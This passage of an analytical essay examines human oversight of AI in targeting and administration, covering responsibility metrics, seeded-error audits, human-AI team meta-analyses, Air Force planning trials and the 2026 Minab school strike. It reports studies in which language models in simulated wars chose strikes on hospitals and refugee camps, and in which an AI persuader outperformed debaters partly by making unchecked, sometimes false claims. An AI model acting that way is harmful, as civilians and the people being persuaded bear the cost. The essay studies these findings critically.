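| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows a problem with the formula, which measures how unpredictable an officer's actions are without accounting for whether they are right. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would follow its recommendations half the time and receive the highest possible score, although she would be exercising no judgement. Anyone who overrides recommendations at random raises the score in the same way.

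A low score can be equally misleading. Suppose a second officer studies every video for ten minutes, reaches her own conclusion, and agrees with good software 95 times out of 100. She scores 0.29, the same as a colleague who approves almost everything without looking and rejects a few items on a whim. Douer and Meyer measure a person's *unique* contribution, so judgements she shares with the machine do not count towards her score. But her agreement could still matter a great deal, because she might have stopped the machine if it had been wrong.

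Their model predicts low scores when the machine is much better than the person at telling targets from harmless objects, because a sensible person then relies on the machine. In their worked example of an autonomous weapon, the human share falls below 20 per cent once the machine's ability to distinguish them is more than double the person's, and comes close to zero when it is more than triple. The share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the person and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, even when the machine is three times as good at making the distinction. For example, an officer who thinks that killing civilians is far worse than the designers assumed will have reasons to overrule good software. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that human judgement about values remains important when machines make better predictions.

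*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual shares and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little, which made their share higher than it should have been and their decisions worse.

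The score also depends heavily on which cases the auditor includes. Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles and flags 100, and an officer approves 95 and never sees the other 9,900. If the auditor examines only the 100 flagged vehicles, the recommendation is always "attack", so it doesn't help predict which five she will reject, and her share is 1.00. If the auditor includes all 10,000, her share is about 0.04, because the software alone decided almost every case. A military could truthfully report the first figure, but the second better describes who determined which vehicles were attacked.

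Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that the person knows how good the machine is and that neither person nor machine changes over time. It also ignores time pressure, so having 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes would affect the score only if it changed what the officer decided. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show whether the major really decided to strike the truck carrying pipes. They describe their demonstration of the model, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), as an initial step towards applying the measure to real systems.

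They establish the narrower but still important point that giving someone the final choice does not guarantee that she affects the outcome. They therefore call broad human-in-the-loop policies misleading. In their example, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have exactly the same share, because both receive the same information and only the default action differs. They also warn that people may end up in the loop merely to satisfy a regulation and then face unjustified liability, which is the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

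### Records that would settle the question

A unit could find out whether its reviewers really decide, but it would need records of how often they override the software, how long they spend on each item, and how many planted errors they catch.

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread, because they don't show whether the rejected recommendations were wrong. If two units each received 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrode 40, both would have an override rate of 4 per cent. If reviewers in the first unit rejected 35 wrong recommendations and five right ones, they would stop most of the software's mistakes. If those in the second rejected 40 at random, they would catch only two of the 50 mistakes on average.

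Review times help to tell such units apart if the log records the time for each item and not just an average. The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the underlying evidence, since a file can sit on a screen for ten minutes while she does something else. A cluster of approvals within a few seconds, with the video unopened, would be strong evidence that nobody had checked those cases, while long review times would be weaker evidence of care.

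Planted errors, often called seeded errors, are the most direct test. Supervisors slip recommendations they know to be wrong into the ordinary workload and count how many the reviewers reject. If the two imaginary units performed as before, the first would catch about 70 of 100 planted errors and the second about four. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. The test should also include correct recommendations, so that a unit cannot pass by rejecting everything.

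In a targeting unit, supervisors would have to make sure no planted error could reach an aircrew, perhaps by running the test on recorded cases. Reviewers who knew about the test might be more alert, though a commander may welcome that. A benefits office could run the test more safely by planting false income gaps in invented claims.

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, to have unrestricted access to examine reported failures of military AI in targeting and intelligence (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). The material the senators released does not independently establish those failures. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Members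 of Congress could ask for override rates, review times and the results of seeded-error tests, but only the first two can come from existing logs. Seeded errors have to be in the workload while people are reviewing it, so an investigator who arrives after a bad strike cannot use them to test the reviews that led to it.

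## Whether teams decide better than people or machines alone

Reviewers who catch most planted errors can still make the outcome worse overall, because they also reject some correct recommendations. Supporters of human-machine teams assume that each partner makes up for the other's weaknesses. If so, a team should do better than either a person or the machine alone. Researchers have compared teams with people in hundreds of experiments, but they also tested the machine alone in far fewer of them.

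### Teams against the stronger partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The paper mainly compared the team with whichever partner did better alone in the same experiment. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, an effect size on the same scale as the *d* in the bank loan experiments.

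On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the stronger partner working alone (*g* = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to let the stronger partner work alone. This is a demanding comparison, because the researchers could identify the stronger partner from the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance.

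The average combines opposite results. Teams beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people were the better of the two, but fell 0.54 short of AI where AI was better. Teams also fell short when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as an officer does when approving or refusing a strike. They seemed to gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

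One group of researchers found that people working with an AI system did worse than the AI alone on one task, but better than either people or the AI alone on another. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

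Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as language models and image generators.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Experiments comparing teams with people | 106 | 451 |
| Experiments that also tested AI alone | 106 | 54 |
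| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the stronger partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Range of uncertainty for the last row | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the figures do not show that the shortfall has grown. Without eight unusual experiments, the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it probably includes little on the strongest current models.

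The 2024 review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies may differ in other ways that explain the benefit. Still, the pattern suggests that having a person approve a machine's complete answer may be one of the less effective ways to combine them.

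### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 choices between two options, such as "launcher" and "civilian truck". A person reviews all 100 and overrides 15. Five overrides correct an error, and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one. The team is right in 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 cases, so it does worse than the machine alone, even though the person corrects half of the machine's errors.

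With two options, a person who can override the machine improves accuracy only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. With more options that share must be higher, because she may replace one wrong answer with another. If she picks the right answer only half the time when she overrides a wrong one, the machine must have been wrong in more than two-thirds of the cases she overrides.

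The general formula is:

**team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − aw**

Here *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the person catches, and *w* is the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. In the example, *c* is 50 per cent and *w* is 11 per cent. As the machine becomes more accurate, she can reject a smaller share of its right answers before the team does worse than the machine alone.

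| Machine's accuracy | Right answers for each error | Most she can wrongly reject if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

This helps to explain why teams did worse when the machine was the stronger partner. Suppose the person, working alone, is right in 80 of 100 cases, the machine is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, and she will be right in only eight of them. If she always insists on her own answer, the team's score falls to 80. She can still help if she can tell those eight cases from the other 18, perhaps because she has read a report that the machine never received.

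Accuracy also counts all errors equally, which few commanders would. Suppose all 15 overrides cancelled strikes, five on civilian trucks and ten on real launchers. If hitting a civilian truck is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the reviewer prevented 45 units of harm and allowed ten. Her review was worthwhile even though it lowered the score from 90 to 85. But the army might get much of the same benefit by setting the software to recommend a strike only when its confidence is higher. The commander would still have to judge the relative harms, but nobody would have to check every truck.

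### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Military staff and software developers use these events to build prototype tools for faster decisions (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*). The main output is a "course of action", an outline plan for a task such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft. The figures come from the Air Force itself.

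| Experiment | People | Machines | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | No separate figure | Planning about seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% faster | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

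Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machines' plans in DASH-2 would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The volume of plans makes human review difficult. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. To keep up at that rate, one reviewer would have about half a second for each solution. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a set of 6,000 would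 contain 1,800 faulty plans. Staff could ask the software for only its best three plans, but its ranking would then determine which options they saw.

The DASH-3 result is the most striking, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, qualified it heavily in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave staff unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

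The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. A fairer test would use a tool chosen beforehand, or compare the best tool with the best human planners. Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 per cent is too large to dismiss, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure.

Although the series is about human-machine teaming, these headline figures compare people with machines and give no score for plans that people finished with the software's help. The published numbers therefore cannot show whether teams did better than the software alone. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes a participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That suggests staff improved some of the plans, but they could also have spoiled good ones, since the tool is right 97 per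 cent of the time. Judging a plan may be easier than writing one, so people whose own plans were viable only 48 per cent of the time might still make good reviewers.

Public reports of later events have not filled this gap. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force tried several more tools over two weeks in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers at a later exercise collected data on workload, and one of them said that a well-designed team can free an operator's attention. That would support Kaushal and colleagues' argument about scarce attention only if the operator uses the freed attention to make better decisions.

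### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is central to information contests, and AI now has a clear advantage in at least one form of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

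| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI raised them by about 21 pence.

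AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

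None of the experiments had a person and AI persuade someone together, so the value of a human partner can only be inferred. If the partner had to read every reply before sending it, a 294-word message would take about 70 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. If she had to verify 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, she would have less than 23 seconds for each. Either check would remove much of the speed that may give AI its advantage. But the researchers limited speed and length together, so it is not yet known how much a delay alone would reduce that advantage.

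A human partner could still make the campaign more honest. False claims persuade about as well as true ones, so a team that cares only about results has little reason to check them, and listeners will rarely catch the errors. Someone also has to decide which cause to promote and whom to approach. These are good reasons to involve a person, even if doing so leaves the persuasion score unchanged or lowers it.

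The study covered paid volunteers in text chats with strangers. A real influence campaign first has to get people to talk, and an existing relationship may help a human do that. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Machines' ability to hold many conversations may therefore matter more than their advantage in any one of them.

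### Language models in simulated crises

Decisions in a crisis require judgement about goals and harm as well as skill. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three language models in simulated air conflicts. He adapted a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, and noted that earlier simulations had measured escalation or cooperation but not the choice of targets. He ran 30 games per model, and in each game one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to strikes.

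| Model | Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Strikes on dual-use targets per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included hospitals and refugee camps. Six countries could each choose up to three actions a turn, which allowed up to 252 actions in a game. Even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of those possible choices, but a commander would still find a single deliberate strike on a hospital intolerable.

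Almost any reviewer could reject a plan that lists "civilian hospital" as the target without spoiling a good recommendation, but so could a simple rule in the software. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, are harder to judge because a strike on one can be lawful or unlawful depending on its military value and the expected civilian harm. The models chose these targets far more often, and a person who judged them well would add something that a list of forbidden targets could not.

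When Drinkall changed only the region in a scenario, Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. An officer reviewing one plan at a time could find each strike reasonable and never notice that the software chose strikes more often in one region. Testers would have to look for that difference before deployment.

The expected civilian harm per strike also rose, from a score of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based these scores on a few past attacks for each type of target, so they are useful for comparing choices but do not predict deaths. The models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. No people played the games, so the results cannot show whether officers would have chosen better targets than the models, or whether a mixed team would have outperformed both.

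### Keeping a person for other reasons

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing a team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If an official has to make the decision, software that helps her is useful even if it would do better without her. Teams did better than people alone in both reviews, though this is the easier test.

An institution may also accept less accurate decisions so that someone can answer for them. A claimant may reasonably want an official who can explain a cut to her benefits and reverse it, even if involving officials causes a few extra mistakes. In the override example, their involvement would cause five more errors in every 100 cases. The people harmed by those errors would gain little from having an official involved if the official had no access to the payroll record and could not explain the result.

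Institutions can reduce the harm from human reviewers' mistakes by choosing carefully which decisions a reviewer can change. A benefits office could pay approved claims automatically and require an official's agreement only for cuts. An army could let a reviewer cancel strikes but not add targets. Her mistakes could then never cause a strike on someone the software had ruled out as a target, though if she cancelled a strike on a launcher, it might kill people elsewhere.

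The person who answers for a decision also need not be the one who reviews each case. Himmelreich argues that a commander answers for the risk he takes when he sends a drone. A colonel who knows a system's error rates, and can defend using it instead of a slower human staff, may be better able to answer for its decisions than a lieutenant who approves its recommendations with little review. But a general defense of the system is less useful to a claimant who wants to know why the office cut her payment.

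### A trial with the missing group

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review came with a score for AI alone, and the headline DASH figures lack a score for the team. A trial that could settle the performance question for a particular task would include every group:

1. Researchers choose the software in advance and assemble cases whose correct answers they know but which the software has never seen. Some come from unfamiliar places, and some contain false data of the sort an enemy might supply.
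2. They assign experienced staff at random to work alone, to see the software's answer first, to see it only after recording their own, or to handle separate parts of the task. The software also works through the same cases alone.
3. Every group has the same information and a realistic time limit, and the workload matches what staff would face in service.
4. Independent judges score the answers without knowing who produced them. They count errors and also weigh the harm each would cause, using values that commanders or officials set beforehand.
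5. The researchers publish how many errors the staff corrected and how many right answers they spoiled. A separate panel asks staff to defend a sample of their decisions.

Each group would need to make roughly 700 decisions for the comparison to distinguish reliably between 90 and 85 per cent accuracy, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If the software alone caused the least harm, the case for having a person approve each decision would have to rest on the fifth step, where staff would need to give better reasons than the software's score.

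## Who has answered for military decisions that went wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and that a separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 had died. American staff had used AI software to prepare the target, so the strike has become a test of competing views on who answers for decisions that people and machines make together.

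Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published the investigation it began in March. The fullest account is a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that many small failures led to the strike, rather than one disastrous choice. They have seen documents that outsiders cannot, but they also chose what to reveal. Their account spreads the blame across dozens of people and a computer program, which may suit an institution that would rather punish nobody.

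### The base that became a school

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that between February and September 2016 the school was walled off from the rest of the compound and given a street entrance with no guard post, according to Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel: Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026). Bloomberg found that by 2018 commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the naval base remained in use fewer than 100 yards away.

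An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database, which informs targeting, still listed the site as a Guard facility. The New York Times had reported part of this in March. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the Times story, US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

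On this account, the central error had existed for years before any software ranked the target. A person with access to both systems and the job of comparing them could have corrected it without AI.

The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Officials cited by Bloomberg instead described a plan to paralyse the Guard's navy. Both accounts could be true, but new intelligence about a commander would have given somebody a reason to look at the building again, which would make it harder to blame the strike on an old database entry alone.

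### From the database to the launch

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve the targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Much of that work went through the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders. The Minab site entered Maven with its military label, alongside other possible targets, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the job took minutes.

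The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets during the campaign, according to The New Indian Express. That is a substantial role, but as far as anyone has shown, the software processed a record that people had already got wrong. None of these accounts claims that it examined a picture of the school and mistook it for a barracks.

Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

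At Central Command, some staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked. The West Point experiment could not detect errors of that kind. They also differ from the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn measured, where people accepted a machine's wrong answer about an aircraft.

After Maven, a target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Several reviews protect much less than they appear to if they all start from the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers would notice a mislabelled school half the time. If they checked independently, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), but if the first reviewer checked the label and the other four trusted it, they would miss it 50 per cent of the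 time.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers working 12 hours a day for four days could give each of 1,000 targets nearly 29 minutes, long enough to open a recent satellite image. The real staff may have had much less time, but even half an hour would not have helped if everyone thought checking the label was somebody else's job.

Civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works around a target, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Pentagon expanded this work after a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning.

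The specialists' review was routine but not required, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school. Still, someone seems most likely to have looked at the playground during that review, because the specialists would have been looking for civilians rather than confirming a military target.

### Who blames whom

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Since the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The change suggests that Palantir could have built this check, which some staff had wrongly assumed was already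 there, before the war, though it doesn't prove that the company was to blame for the mistake.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the decision, EconoTimes reports. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Filler would welcome both statements because they leave responsibility with the chain of command. Neither statement identifies a person who should answer for Minab.

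Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, partly for weakening the protections for civilians. According to the Iranian agency Mehr, which cites the Associated Press, Massie rejected the "fog of war" as an excuse for what happened at the school because the military had had months to choose its first targets. Officials say they had days. Both claims could be true if the site had been a known candidate for years and only the final list was rushed. In that case, the rush explains less than the officials imply.

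The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went furthest, finding in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Its report concluded that the failure to update the database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

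News reports disagree about which war crime the mission meant. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, and several other accounts quote a finding of an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes instead reports the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". That phrase suggests that the attackers aimed at something they knew to be civilian, but the rest of the evidence suggests that they believed the label.

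A prosecutor would also have to prove what an individual knew, whereas the mission wrote about what "the US" was aware of. The analyst knew that the site had changed but did not choose the target, and the people who approved it may have known nothing of the note. Even awareness of a substantial risk falls short of the Rome Statute's usual test of intent and knowledge. Other international tribunals have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so the mission's reasoning has some legal basis, but it supports a claim against the state much better than a charge against an officer.

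The US government rejects the findings. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department did not consider the report credible, and the Pentagon declined to discuss it. According to Shalev, the mission had written to the US government three times and got no answer.

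### The strike in six steps

| Step | Who took part | Their reported role | What might have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Satellite operators | Photographed the wall, the street entrance and the playground | Nothing further, since the pictures existed |
| Analyse | The 2019 analyst; the Defense Intelligence Agency | The analyst noted the changes elsewhere; the main database kept the old label | Copying the note into the database |
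| Recommend | Central Command's planners, using Palantir's Maven | Put the site on the list for the first day | A warning about the age of the record |
| Decide | Central Command's lawyers and commanders, working to the administration's timetable | Approved the site as a military target | Recent imagery, a civilian-harm review or a shorter list |
| Act | Launch crews | Fired two missiles at the coordinates they received | Very little |
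| Review | Central Command's investigators, Hegseth, Congress and the UN | Investigated, withheld, requested or published findings | Too late for Minab |

Hegseth and the administration decided how many targets to strike at once and how many specialists would check for civilians, so they do not fit into a single row. They may never have seen the Minab file, but on Himmelreich's view they could still answer for the risk because they controlled both numbers.

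Apparently nobody had the duty to ask, between "analyse" and "decide", how old the label was. Palantir thought the government was responsible for this, and some government staff thought Maven was doing it. Longo proposed giving every role a written list of duties to address this sort of problem. Filler could also count Minab as evidence for his view, because someone in authority could have assigned the duty and did not.

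### An inquiry without a public result

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Bloomberg. Donald Trump at first said Iran had hit the school. By June he said nobody had done it on purpose, and in July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Shalev reports that on 19 May Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News, citing the same CNN report, writes that nobody ever ordered that review. Either version would leave a serious gap, because an intelligence review is the obvious way to find out why nothing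 came of the 2019 note.

Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost complete for months. As of 22 November the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which relays an article in The Atlantic. According to the same article, the Pentagon refused to let senators from both parties visit bases in the region during the war.

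Congress has the power to judge the decision and impose consequences, but it has not received the explanation. The officials withholding the report could release it, so this part of the failure has little to do with what Maven can or cannot do.

### Four earlier mistakes, and a fifth

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew fitted the data to the attack they were expecting. The Pentagon dropped a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the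 Iranian dead, without admitting legal liability.

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy fighter over Iraq, killing the pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado loss found fault with the system's classification rules, the Patriot crew's training and the jet's identification equipment, which had probably failed. It also noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. No punishment of a crew member, commander or engineer became public.

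The attack in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 depended much more on people. An American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. When their targeting system led them to an open field, they chose the hospital because it roughly matched a spoken description of the building. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites. Staff at headquarters had the list and received the target's coordinates before the attack, but did not notice that they matched a protected site.

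The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz, including a general. Penalties ranged from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, argued that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry and did not accept that administrative penalties were enough.

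On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew and their analysts followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb. Their missile killed the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the analysts had taken ordinary errands as confirmation of a plot, but that nobody had broken the law. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

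| Case | What the machine did | Official explanation | Known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Recorded the airliner's climb correctly | Report within seven weeks | None |
| Patriot, 2003 | Misclassified friendly aircraft | Summaries of the inquiries | None made public |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Pointed the crew at an empty field | Redacted report within seven months | 16 people |
| Kabul, 2021 | Supplied video for people to interpret | Main findings within about ten weeks | None |
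| Minab, 2026 | Processed and ranked an outdated record | None by 22 November | None announced |

The closest parallel to Minab is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, intending to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. Its officers used an unsound method to locate the arms agency, and the military databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. No AI was involved. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others the following year, so it is possible to trace a mistake involving an outdated database to particular people and penalise them.

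### Whether AI made the difference

Five cases are too few to establish whether automation shields people from discipline, and they differ in much besides automation, including the victims' nationality and how much pressure the victims' governments or employers could apply. If automation did shield people, penalties should be lighter where the machine did more. Kunduz fits that pattern, since people made the decision largely from a spoken description and the discipline was the heaviest of the five. Kabul does not fit, because nobody was punished even though people interpreted the video themselves. On the Vincennes the machine was right, which should have made it easier to blame the crew, but the Pentagon still declined to.

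They do show that there was no tradition of strict accountability for AI to end. Another inquiry from the Iran war supports this. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and survivors accused their generals of ignoring warnings that the post had no protection against drones. The Army's investigation recommended no discipline, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. An official said its purpose was to establish facts, not wrongdoing. Families were not briefed until mid-November, and several told CBS News, in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, that they were frustrated by a lack of accountability. The case was a failure to protect a base, not a strike on a target chosen by American software.

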